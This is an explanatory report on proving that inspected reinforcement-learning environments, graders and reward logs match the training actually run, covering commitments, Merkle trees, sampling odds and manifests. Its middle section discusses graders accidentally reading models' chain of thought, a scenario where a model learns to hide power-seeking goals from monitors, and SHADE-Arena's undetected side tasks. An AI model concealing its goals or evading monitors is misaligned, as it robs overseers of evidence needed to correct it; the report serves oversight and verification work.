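# Proving that inspected training environments and reward logs match the training actually run

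## What an inspection of training environments leaves unproven

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated behavior more likely. Developers use it to teach models to solve math problems, write software and operate tools over many steps. An outside inspector who suspects that a developer rewarded some worrying behavior, such as resisting shutdown, would therefore naturally examine the tasks, the scoring code and the record of scores.

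Even a thorough inspection can show nothing about the model, because the documents may describe a different training run from the one that produced it. The developer may have run different code from the code it showed, or trained the model again the following week. A developer can also misdescribe its own run in good faith, for instance if the scoring procedure read the model's private reasoning when the developer thought it read only the final answer.

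*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover makes claims about a training run and is usually the developer or the data center's operator. The verifier checks those claims and may be an auditor, a regulator or, under a treaty, another state. The declaration is the prover's statement of which runs took place and which code, data and scoring procedures they used.

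### The training loop

In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete public account of a large training run. Their employer, Prime Intellect, released the 106-billion-parameter model with its training software and environments, so outsiders can inspect the parts of the training loop.

The loop starts with an environment, meaning the task, tools and surrounding software in which the model acts. In INTELLECT-3, each environment is an installable Python package containing a dataset of tasks, a procedure for running an attempt, and one or more reward functions. Each task includes a prompt and whatever the scoring needs, such as the right answer or a set of tests. One of the software engineering environments gives the model a code repository with an open bug, lets it run commands for up to 200 turns, and then runs the repository's tests.

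An episode, or "rollout", is one recorded attempt at a task. For every update, INTELLECT-3 made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 episodes. While the model writes, the software records the tokens it produces (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and the probability the model gave to each. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a somewhat fuller record that also includes the model's input text, the reason it stopped and the version of the model that was running. Developers keep these fields because the learning algorithm needs them, but they are also much of what an auditor would ask for.

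The grader, a program or model, then scores the episode to produce the reward. It often has several parts. In INTELLECT-3's mathematics environment, a rule-based checker compares the final answer with the correct one. Because that checker rejects a fair number of correct answers, a second language model rechecks every answer it marked wrong. Other environments add up several scores with adjustable weights.

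The trainer then turns rewards into changes in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. It does not use the raw reward. For each attempt *i* at a task it computes an advantage,

A_i = S_i − mean(S),

where S_i is the reward for that attempt and the mean runs over all attempts at the same task. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the update makes the successful token sequences more likely and the others less so. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. After the update the trainer sends the new weights back to the machines that generate episodes, and the loop starts again. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint.

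Large systems overlap these steps. INTELLECT-3's software updates the model's weights while episodes are still running, so several versions of the model can produce a single episode. The software discards episodes that span more than eight versions. It also stops sampling tasks that the model always solves and excludes attempts during which code execution failed. Because of this filtering, an inspector who has a list of episodes and rewards doesn't yet know which of them trained the model.

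### What the inspector takes on trust

Someone who reads the declared environments and the reward log, finds nothing alarming and concludes that the model is free of the suspected training has accepted five further claims:

1. The code that the inspector read is the code that ran.
2. The scores in the log came from the declared grader.
3. Those scores, and no others, produced the weight updates.
4. The weights at the end of the run are the weights that the developer released.
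5. No other training shaped the model, before, during or after the run.

Environments change constantly, so even confirming that the inspected code is the code that ran, which looks like the easiest check, can be difficult. Prime Intellect's developers version environments separately from the trainer, which loads them by name. Two versions can share a name but differ in one line of a reward function. The judge model, its instructions, the test cases and the weight on each score matter as much as the code.

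A reward log is a file that anyone with access can write. Small mismatches between records also occur in honest work. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific codebases into environments, reports a run whose 87 tasks split into 64 and 23, while the validation log for the same run covers 21. The paper discloses this difference, and nothing suggests that it matters. But a verifier who found such a gap in a secret run would have to work out whether it was a bookkeeping error.

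Even if the reward log is accurate and the scores in it are genuine, it doesn't show how the weights were produced, because the filters, the averaging and the trainer all come between the score and the update. The trained model may also differ from the one released to the public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) raises the same difficulty for safety tests, where the verifier has to know that the code and weights being tested match those in training or deployment.

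The claim that no other training took place is the broadest, and probably the most important for an inspector looking for one particular kind of reward. Even an ordinary run can involve a lot of other training. The INTELLECT-3 team did two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, before the reinforcement learning. It also ran multiple ablations (trial runs that compare settings) on the same 512-chip cluster within the same two months. None of this is suspicious, but a declaration would have to list all of it. Because supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards, a developer could use it to teach a model to avoid shutdown without leaving a trace in any reward log.

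Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four subgoals that fit these claims well. Subgoal 1.A is to show that the declared uses of computing power are accurate, meaning that the prover did the training it describes. Subgoal 1.B is to show that those uses comply with the rules. Subgoal 2.A is to show that the declared clusters did no large undeclared work, and subgoal 2.B is to show that the prover has no large hidden clusters.

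Inspecting environments addresses subgoal 1.B, which Baker and colleagues define on the assumption that 1.A already holds. The inspector usually has no assurance that it does. Claims about code, scores, updates and final weights belong to 1.A, and the claim that no other training took place belongs to 2.A and 2.B. On declared clusters, the verifier can check for other training with compute accounting, which compares how much computation the chips could have done with how much the declared uses explain. Hidden clusters require other methods, such as tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction.

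The division matters because a determined prover will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest subgoal. If checks would expose a forged reward log 96 times in 100 but an undeclared run only 3 times in 100, the overall chance is about 3 in 100. Baker and colleagues call this a heuristic because it ignores a prover who commits several small violations in different places.

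Their framework also covers only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation cannot distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. In their example, checking a rule on 90 percent of a frontier model's training data is in scope, while checking it on 100 percent may not be. That is good enough for many rules, but it is a problem for an inspector who needs to know whether a particular reward appeared anywhere.

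### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Most methods for proving that the inspected environments and logs match the actual training start by committing the prover to a single account of what happened. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

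A commitment uses a hash to fix a file's contents without revealing them. The prover gives the verifier the hash and keeps the file secret. If the verifier later sees the file, it hashes the file and checks that the result matches the hash it was given. If an outsider could guess the contents, the prover adds a long random value to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess by hashing the guess.

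A prover who knows which records the verifier will inspect can tidy them up first, unless it has already committed to all its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) bases its monitoring design on getting that commitment before the verifier chooses what to inspect. Devices on the cables in and out of a data center hash all the traffic as it passes. The verifier keeps only the hashes and can later challenge the prover to produce the data behind any of them for checks in a secure facility.

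A Merkle tree lets a verifier check one episode in a log of ten million without seeing the rest, whereas a single hash of the whole log would require all of it. The prover hashes each episode, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the step on the results until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the prover to every episode. To show that an episode belongs to the log, the prover reveals it and the neighboring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the path and compares the result with the root. For ten million episodes the path has 24 levels, so the proof adds 768 bytes to the episode.

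A prover can commit to a forged log as easily as to an honest one, so a commitment does not establish that the log is true. It stops the prover from changing the log later, but the verifier still has to test the log, normally by recomputing part of it.

### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

Repeating the computation is not simple, because with large models the same code often gives different results. Computers store most of the numbers involved with a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

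A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and many things change the order of addition, which can change the rounded result. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several, including the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together), the choice of routine for the same multiplication, and the chip's architecture. Higher numerical precision shrinks the differences but does not guarantee identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

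*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post by Horace He, identifies varying batch size as the main reason the same request can produce different outputs. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on one chip gives results that agree to the last bit. But processing the same row of numbers in a bigger batch can change its result, because the software splits the sums up differently. A server's batch size depends on how busy it is, so the arithmetic for the same request can vary from moment to moment. He asked a 235-billion-parameter model the same question 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick its most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City, and the responses diverged further after that.

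A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and everything the model writes after that may differ, including the answer that the grader sees. If a verifier regenerates an episode and gets a different score, the mismatch alone does not prove that anyone cheated.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication because developers generate episodes with one piece of software and train with another. Senghaas and colleagues found that identical weights could produce significantly different token probabilities in the two, enough to crash a run after several days unless the algorithm corrected for it. In the *ScienceIDE* runs, the generating software also works at lower numerical precision than the trainer. The weight update can also vary in a way that text generation doesn't, because a common routine in the backward pass, where the trainer works out how to change each weight, lets parts of the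 chip add their results in whatever order they finish.

Replication can be made exact, but the computation runs slower. With routines that keep the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers in He's test were identical. In a separate speed test on a small model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with these routines after some tuning. Baker and colleagues add other measures, such as recording the random seeds, replaying whole batches and using integer arithmetic, and they judge that exact replication of text generation is feasible. Without exact replication, the verifier has to accept results that are close, so it needs to know how much honest runs differ. A dishonest change smaller than that difference will pass.

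### How many episodes to check

Nobody will recompute an entire large run, so the verifier checks a sample. In a hypothetical run, a prover declares 2,000 environments and 10,000 weight updates, with 1,024 episodes per update, for a total of 10.24 million episodes. The run used 4,000 of a cluster's 10,000 accelerators (specialized AI chips) for 20 days.

These figures are plausible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 512 episodes per step for a 32-billion-parameter model, and INTELLECT-3's training used 4,096 per update on 480 accelerators. The suite in *RLVE* (2025) has 400 environments, a fifth of the number in the example.

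Suppose the prover falsified a fraction *f* of the logged episodes. One random check lands on an honest episode with probability 1 − f. All of *k* independent checks do so with probability (1 − f)^k, and the chance of finding at least one falsified episode is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

The size of the log does not appear in the formula. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which detect falsification of 0.1 percent of records with a probability of 96 percent, and that holds for a log of any length. The same 3,200 checks do much worse against something rarer:

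| Share of episodes falsified | Episodes in the illustrative run | Chance that 3,200 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 102,400 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,240 | 96% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,024 | 27% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 102 | 3% | about 300,000 |

The third row corresponds to one whole falsified update out of 10,000, which the verifier would probably miss. A hundred bad episodes in ten million amount to a tenth of the batch for a single update. Whether they could give a model a lasting disposition is an empirical question that the formula cannot answer.

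These odds fall if a check detects a falsified episode only half the time, say because the tolerance for numerical drift is wide. That halves the effective f, and the 96 percent in the table drops to about 80. The verifier can raise the odds by concentrating checks on a suspect environment. An average environment in the illustrative run accounts for 5,120 episodes. If all 102 falsified episodes are in one such environment, 200 random checks inside it find at least one about 98 percent of the time. Reading the environments first helps the verifier decide which ones to check more heavily.

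Checks on the log cannot find an episode that the prover never logged. *RLVE*, whose models include one of 7 billion parameters, reports that a single reinforcement-learning run takes roughly 350 to 1,500 chip-hours, depending on model size, response length and the number of training steps. A chip-hour is one accelerator available or running for one hour. Over its 20 days, the illustrative run used 1.92 million of the cluster's 4.8 million available chip-hours. A short undeclared run at *RLVE*'s upper figure would use about 0.03 percent of the cluster's capacity, though a larger model would need more.

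## Cases in which the rewards used in training differed from the developer's account

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their graders had read text that the company meant to withhold from them. These were mistakes, not deliberate substitutions of one grader for another. Both developers misunderstood what their rewards depended on, even though they had full access to their own code and logs.

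The text was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning, or have other models read it, to catch a model that is planning to misbehave. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitorability of this reasoning, roughly how well a reader can spot misbehavior from it, as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. If a grader penalizes reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good while still misbehaving.

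A grader can penalize candid reasoning even if nobody tells it to judge the reasoning. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task reach the same correct answer. A grader that receives only the answers gives each attempt a score of 1, so the model learns nothing from the task. A grader that also receives the reasoning might deduct 0.1 from the one attempt that mentions a dishonest shortcut. That attempt then has an advantage of about −0.094 and the others about +0.006, so the update makes the candid reasoning less likely. The reward log shows fifteen scores of 1 and one of 0.9, which looks like ordinary variation.

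### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which score responses by how good they seem. The error affected environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, for office tasks, and for a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

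Before training, Anthropic had inspected its environments for reward hacks, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task, and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its reward. It found and fixed numerous problems. A separate review, close to what an outside inspector worried about shutdown evasion would do, looked for environments that might reward power-seeking and found nothing concerning. Yet the environments that leaked reasoning to the scoring code still reached training. A reviewer asking whether a task rewards the wrong behavior has little reason to check which parts of the transcript that code receives.

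Anthropic said it did not know how much the error had changed the model. One relevant result, on SHADE-Arena, got worse. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving itself away. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, so this result alone can't show how much of the increase came from the error.

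A smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that it affected less than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood thinks even this could plausibly have affected the model's behavior, because the last part of training may be particularly influential. Its main criticism is that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the small error, which might have prevented the large one.

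Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an older model, but Redwood attributes this to a miscommunication in which Anthropic seems to have had unclear priorities about whether to keep the reasoning from them. The facts came out around a pilot risk report, which Anthropic produced partly to try out internal and external review. Redwood credits METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with helping to clarify them. If nobody had settled the policy, the code may have done what its programmers intended, and a verifier would have had to establish what the policy was before calling the graders' access an error.

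In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the public document describing the model and its tests, to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. The models for which Anthropic later disclosed a leak include Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, but not Opus 4.5.

Anthropic revised its estimates of the share of episodes that leaked reasoning and went into training in a Risk Report. The report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the new estimates as 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview, 0.2 percent for Opus 4.6, 1.4 percent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 percent for Opus 4.8, and 2.7 percent for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also admitted that it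 had believed almost all the leaks were gone, but then found more.

The estimate for Mythos Preview had fallen from about 8 percent to 5.1 percent. The August figure counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which might explain part of the drop, since training software discards some of the episodes it generates. The revision for Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret because Anthropic's April document gave the 8 percent figure for Mythos Preview and said only that the error "also affected" the other two models, while Redwood later took the figure to apply to all three. Either way, Anthropic was still revising its account of the rewards four months after the first disclosure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that the 2.7 percent is a lower bound and that Anthropic aims for less than 0.1 percent with its new controls.

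According to thezvi's summary of the report, Anthropic believed by August that the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less monitorable, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful to what the model was doing.

The August report also disclosed an error in supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so no reward log would have shown it. Anthropic had built a dataset of transcripts that already contained bad behavior, to teach the model to report it. A bug gave every turn by the model full weight in training, so the model also learned to produce the bad behavior. At that stage, it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue misbehavior that someone had written into its transcript. For the final Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the dataset was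 used.

### OpenAI's scan of its past runs

When Redwood criticized Anthropic in April, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure, and said it had heard that OpenAI staff put a lot of effort into this. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic.

OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when training grades a chain of thought, and it ran the system on earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written after OpenAI shared a draft of its disclosure, reports that language-model graders had access to the reasoning of the model being trained in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. These included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of episodes,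 though Redwood found it unclear whether that meant 1.5 percent of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion of it.

OpenAI then tested whether the exposure had done any harm. It compared scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning. These scores differed about as often as scores from two graders without access whose instructions were slightly different. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

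In another set of experiments, researchers deliberately graded reasoning to see how much of this pressure it takes to change it. Various amounts of training did not change the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had in any released model.

### What Redwood accepted and what it could not rule out

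Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimated that the tests removed about 80 percent of the concern that the news would otherwise have added about deploying these models. A large, worrying effect would probably have shown up in the tests.

The comparison might have missed a small effect. Redwood argues that graders with slightly different instructions could plausibly disagree on 3 percent of episodes, so the comparison could not detect a grader that changed its score in 1 percent of cases because it had seen the reasoning. In a huge training run, that could still put a lot of pressure on the reasoning. As a rough illustration, Redwood supposes a run of ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1 percent of the scores in the affected 1.5 percent of episodes, about 1.5 billion tokens would have been subject to that pressure.

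Redwood also describes a scenario that fits all the published evidence. In it, the model writes that it wants power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those episodes. This would involve only 15 episodes per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic error). During training, the model stops saying that it wants power but still wants it. Its reasoning is otherwise unchanged, so the monitorability score does not change.

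The reviewer saw perhaps a 3 percent chance that the accident had taught the models to hide power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning. Even then, a model that tried to do something damaging would probably still reveal it in its reasoning. The main harm would be losing evidence that the model had goals its developer did not intend. The habit could also pass to later models, since OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones.

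OpenAI could probably have settled some of these questions with unpublished information. Its staff told Redwood they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough episodes to notice a model announcing such goals. The scale of the reinforcement learning, which Redwood calls the most important fact missing from the post, is commercially sensitive. Without it, an outsider has to take OpenAI's word that nearly all its experiments exposed more samples than the accident did, and cannot compare the accident with other research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions after seeing a draft of the review.

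How convincing the evidence looks therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood finds the post very reasonable if the unknown details favor OpenAI. The post looks somewhat weaker if the reader ignores claims that OpenAI did not support. Redwood considers it "absolutely not convincing" if the reader assumes that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade. A treaty partner checking a rival's training run would have to assume something similar about the rival.

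### What a log must record to reveal such an error

A typical episode record contains the model's tokens, including its reasoning, and the score, but it does not show whether the reasoning reached the grader. Software removes what the grader should not receive from the transcript and passes the rest to the grader. If the removal fails, the record looks the same as if it had worked. To find the error, an auditor needs the exact grader input, meaning every word that a grading model received, including its instructions, or every value that a grading program could read.

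Redwood estimates that checking 100 random samples of that input would probably have caught Anthropic's 8 percent error, provided that the person checking knew to look for exposed reasoning. Noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and a process to catch most faulty environments before training a couple of person-weeks. The sampling formula from the previous section bears this out for the 8 percent figure, but 100 samples do much worse for the smaller leaks:

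| Disclosed case | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | about 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | about 210 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
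| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| Opus 4.6, earlier small error | under 0.01% | under 1% | over 30,000 |

A fault in an environment's code tends to recur whenever that environment runs, so an auditor can find it more reliably than by random sampling. Checking one input from each of the 2,000 environments in the illustrative run would expose any environment that always leaks, however rarely the run used it. This check could still miss a leak that occurs only under unusual conditions.

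Redwood also proposes an automated check in which the auditor takes a recorded episode, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is influencing the reward. But a grader that receives the reasoning and is almost never affected by it will pass this check, for the same reason that OpenAI's comparison could not exclude a 1 percent effect. Reading the grader's input shows whether it received the reasoning, even if the score did not change.

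An auditor with a complete record of grader inputs could confirm that no grader ever received the chain of thought, but the reasoning might still have become less informative. Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models do some of their thinking in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to read, and that this has shaped their reasoning more than the accidental leaks have. Training on answers alone can also change how a model writes its reasoning.

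The disclosed errors would also have passed many checks designed to catch a dishonest developer. Checking the run against a manifest, the committed list of everything that determines its rewards, would have confirmed that the leaking code was the code that ran. Grading the episodes again with the same code would have leaked the same reasoning to the graders and produced similar scores. The code and the scores were genuine, and only the developer's description of what the graders could see was wrong. To make such an error detectable, the developer has to declare which parts of an episode each grader may read, so that a verifier can compare the declaration with the inputs the graders received.

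## Fixing environment and grader code with cryptographic commitments

The rewards depend on many settings, including what each grader may read. The manifest lists each setting with its hash, and the developer commits to this list before training starts.

### What belongs in the manifest

An item belongs in the manifest if changing it could change a reward, or change which rewards reach the trainer.

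| Item | How it affects the rewards |
|---|---|
| Environment source code | Sets up the task, runs the tools and decides when an episode ends |
| Container images (packaged copies of the software an environment runs in) and dependencies | A new version of one library can make a correct program fail its tests |
| Agent software and its configuration | Writes the system prompt, offers tools and shortens long histories |
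| Task prompts | Tell the model what to do |
| Hidden tests and reference answers | Decide what counts as success |
| Grader code, with the parts of an episode it may read | Turns the episode into a score |
| Grader model's weights, prompt and sampling settings | Determine how a grading model judges the same answer |
| Rule that combines scores | Can reverse which of two attempts comes out ahead |
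| Task-sampling weights and filters | Decide how often each environment contributes, and which episodes the trainer discards |
| Random seeds | Select tasks and tokens when everything else is equal |
| Network permissions | Decide whether the model can look up an answer or act on outside systems |

Researchers already record much of this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping the code version, the environment and simulator versions, the configuration file with any overrides, the seeds, the evaluation scripts, and the hardware and software used. These records help honest researchers repeat their own experiments, but a verifier also has to consider what a developer might leave out, by accident or on purpose.

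Developers often identify code by the label that a version-control system gives to each saved version of a project. If a programmer edits a file and starts the run without saving the edit to the project's history, the label points to code that didn't run. *FSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, therefore describes records that include both the label and a "dirty flag", which marks such edits. A manifest avoids the problem by hashing the files themselves.

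A hash of the whole program can leave out settings that change how it runs. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models inside KCoder, a coding agent also used in production. They identified the program by its hash and used the same program for training and deployment. But a launch option puts KCoder into a training mode, which switches off automatic summaries, memory updates and other background calls to the model. The hash is the same in either mode, so the manifest must also include the launch options and configuration files.

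Task sampling can be hard to specify in a commitment. Li and colleagues fixed an ordered list of tasks in advance, which is easy to hash. INTELLECT-3's software stops sampling tasks that the model always solves, so the order depends on how training goes. The manifest for such a run has to contain the rule for choosing tasks, and the reward log has to list the tasks sampled.

The commitment covers much more in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking outsourced training. Before the hired company starts, the customer publishes the initial model, the dataset, the training policy and the details needed to repeat the computation, including the data order, randomness and numerical settings. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data during training. The manifest can therefore fix the environments and graders in advance, but the prover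 has to commit to the episodes as the model produces them.

The customer in OVIG also has a strong incentive to write a complete specification. A developer under inspection writes its own manifest and may not share that incentive, so the verifier has to judge whether anything is missing.

### Building, hashing and lodging

The inspector reads source code, but the cluster runs a package or container image built from it. A hash of the image alone doesn't show which source the image was built from. If the build is reproducible, anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets the same image, bit for bit. The inspector can then build the source they have read, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in the manifest.

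Ordinary builds often fail this test, for instance because the build program writes the current time into a file or downloads the newest version of a library. The developer has to remove such variation, usually by setting timestamps to a fixed value and specifying an exact version of every dependency.

If a build isn't reproducible, the verifier has to rely on a statement of how the build was done, called provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a software security specification, grades these statements. At level 1 of its Build track, provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At level 3, the platform has strong protection against tampering, and forging the provenance would require exploiting a vulnerability beyond most adversaries' abilities. At level 2 and above, the platform may also generate the provenance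 by reproducing the build afterwards.

These levels are most useful when the platform is independent of the software's producer. A large AI developer may run its own platform, and a verifier who distrusts the developer then has little reason to trust the platform's signature. A reproducible build avoids this problem because the verifier can repeat it.

Reproducible builds do not extend to model weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, rule out checking weights by retraining, which is very expensive for a large model and may not produce identical weights. A manifest can fix a grading model's weights by recording their hash, but the hash cannot be used to verify how the developer trained the model.

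Once the files are final, the prover hashes them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) recommends hashing each file of a moderate or large model separately, so that the producer can compute the hashes in parallel and a user can check only the files it needs. The producer then lists the hashes in a canonical form, an agreed way of writing the entries, and can derive a single root hash for the whole collection.

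*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which uses a hashed ledger of reinforcement-learning updates, describes a subtle failure in which equivalent runs get different hashes because the hash also covers incidental information. In a manifest, the date and the programmer's notes should be recorded beside an item's hash but left out of the hashed data. Otherwise, identical grader code would get a new hash each time someone listed it.

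The prover combines each hash with a secret random value:

leaf_i = H(r_i ‖ H(item_i)),

where H is the hash function, r_i is the random value for item *i*, and ‖ means writing one string after the other. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, call such a commitment "binding", because nobody can open it to different contents, and "hiding", because it reveals nothing about them.

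Each item in the manifest needs its own random value, because opening one item reveals the hashes of some others. Without random values, a verifier could work out what some of those items contain by hashing guesses and comparing the results. This would be easiest for items with only a few possible contents, such as whether an environment may use the internet, and for environments that are public packages.

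The 2,000 environments of the illustrative run fit into a Merkle tree with 11 levels, since 2^11 = 2,048. The 48 spare places can hold settings for the whole run, such as the rule for sampling tasks. To open one environment, the prover hands over its files, its random value and 11 neighboring hashes, one for each level. The hashes are 32 bytes each, so this inclusion proof takes 352 bytes, however large the environment is. Each environment can also be a small tree of up to 16 items, so that the prover can open the grader and keep the rest secret. This adds four hashes to the proof, for a total of 480 bytes.

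Before training starts, the prover submits the root to a third party, which can be a regulator or auditor that records when the root arrived, or a public registry. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) adapts one such registry, Rekor, for machine learning. Rekor is part of Sigstore, a set of open-source tools for signing software. It is an append-only log, so its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without leaving evidence. Su and colleagues use a blockchain for the same purpose.

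The registry entry shows that the manifest existed by that date. It doesn't show that training started afterwards, so the verifier needs other evidence of the start date, such as compute records. The verifier should also see every root that the prover registered for the run, so that the prover cannot pick a convenient one later.

The verifier chooses which items to open only after the prover has submitted the root. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 environments reward the behavior that worries the verifier. If the verifier opens 200 at random, it has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one environment rewards the behavior, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the verifier has to open all 2,000 to be sure of finding it. Reading 2,000 environments is a lot of work, but it is far more practical than checking ten million episodes.

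Hashing the files takes little computing time. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter grading model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would finish in under two and a half minutes. Storage is probably the larger burden, because the prover has to keep every file, including old container images, for as long as the verifier may ask for it. Nobody can open the commitment without the file, so the verifier should treat a missing file as a failed check.

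### Repairs during a run

Environments have faults, and a developer that could never change its manifest would have to keep training on broken tasks. Li and colleagues measured how common faults were in TMax-15K, a public collection of tasks for agents that use the command line. Before training, they put all 14,601 task instances through the software that would run them. Each task comes with a test that checks its starting state, such as whether the files the model needs are in place.

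The resulting frozen manifest marks 6.9 percent of the instances as invalid, including 5.9 percent that fail the test of their own starting state. If these are percentages of all 14,601 tasks, they come to about 1,000 and 860. Li and colleagues recorded a reason for each deterministic failure and retried tasks that failed because of temporary infrastructure errors. Without this check, the model could have received zeros for tasks that were already broken when it started.

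They also froze the starting checkpoint, seed, task order and training settings in one manifest before any of the runs they compared. They kept the manifest with their own run logs, so an outsider would have to take their word for when they froze it. Depositing its hash with a third party would have let outsiders check the date.

An inspection before training cannot find every flaw. The model may discover a way to cheat a grader in the third week of training, and the developer will want to fix the grader at once. With dated versions, the developer keeps the old manifest in place and files a new one before using the repaired grader. The new manifest lists the date, the old and new hashes of the changed item, the reason for the change, and the first weight update it applies to.

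Each new version should also include a hash of the one before. Abdullah (2026), in *MathLedger*, a prototype for recording how a system learns from checked proofs, gives the formula

L_t = H(L_{t−1} ‖ R_t),

where R_t is the Merkle root of the newest block of records and L_t is the hash that now stands for the whole history. If someone alters an old block, every later value of L changes too, and the latest one no longer matches the value in the registry.

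The additions are small. If 6.9 percent of the environments in the illustrative run, or 138, needed repairs, even a separate version for each repair would add only 138 roots, totaling 4,416 bytes. To compute each root, the prover rehashes only the repaired item and the 11 levels above it.

The reward log has to record which version of the manifest each episode ran under. In a large system, some episodes are still running when the developer deploys a repair, so the date alone may not show which grader scored them. The developer also has to keep the faulty version, because a verifier who grades an old episode with the repaired code may get a different score.

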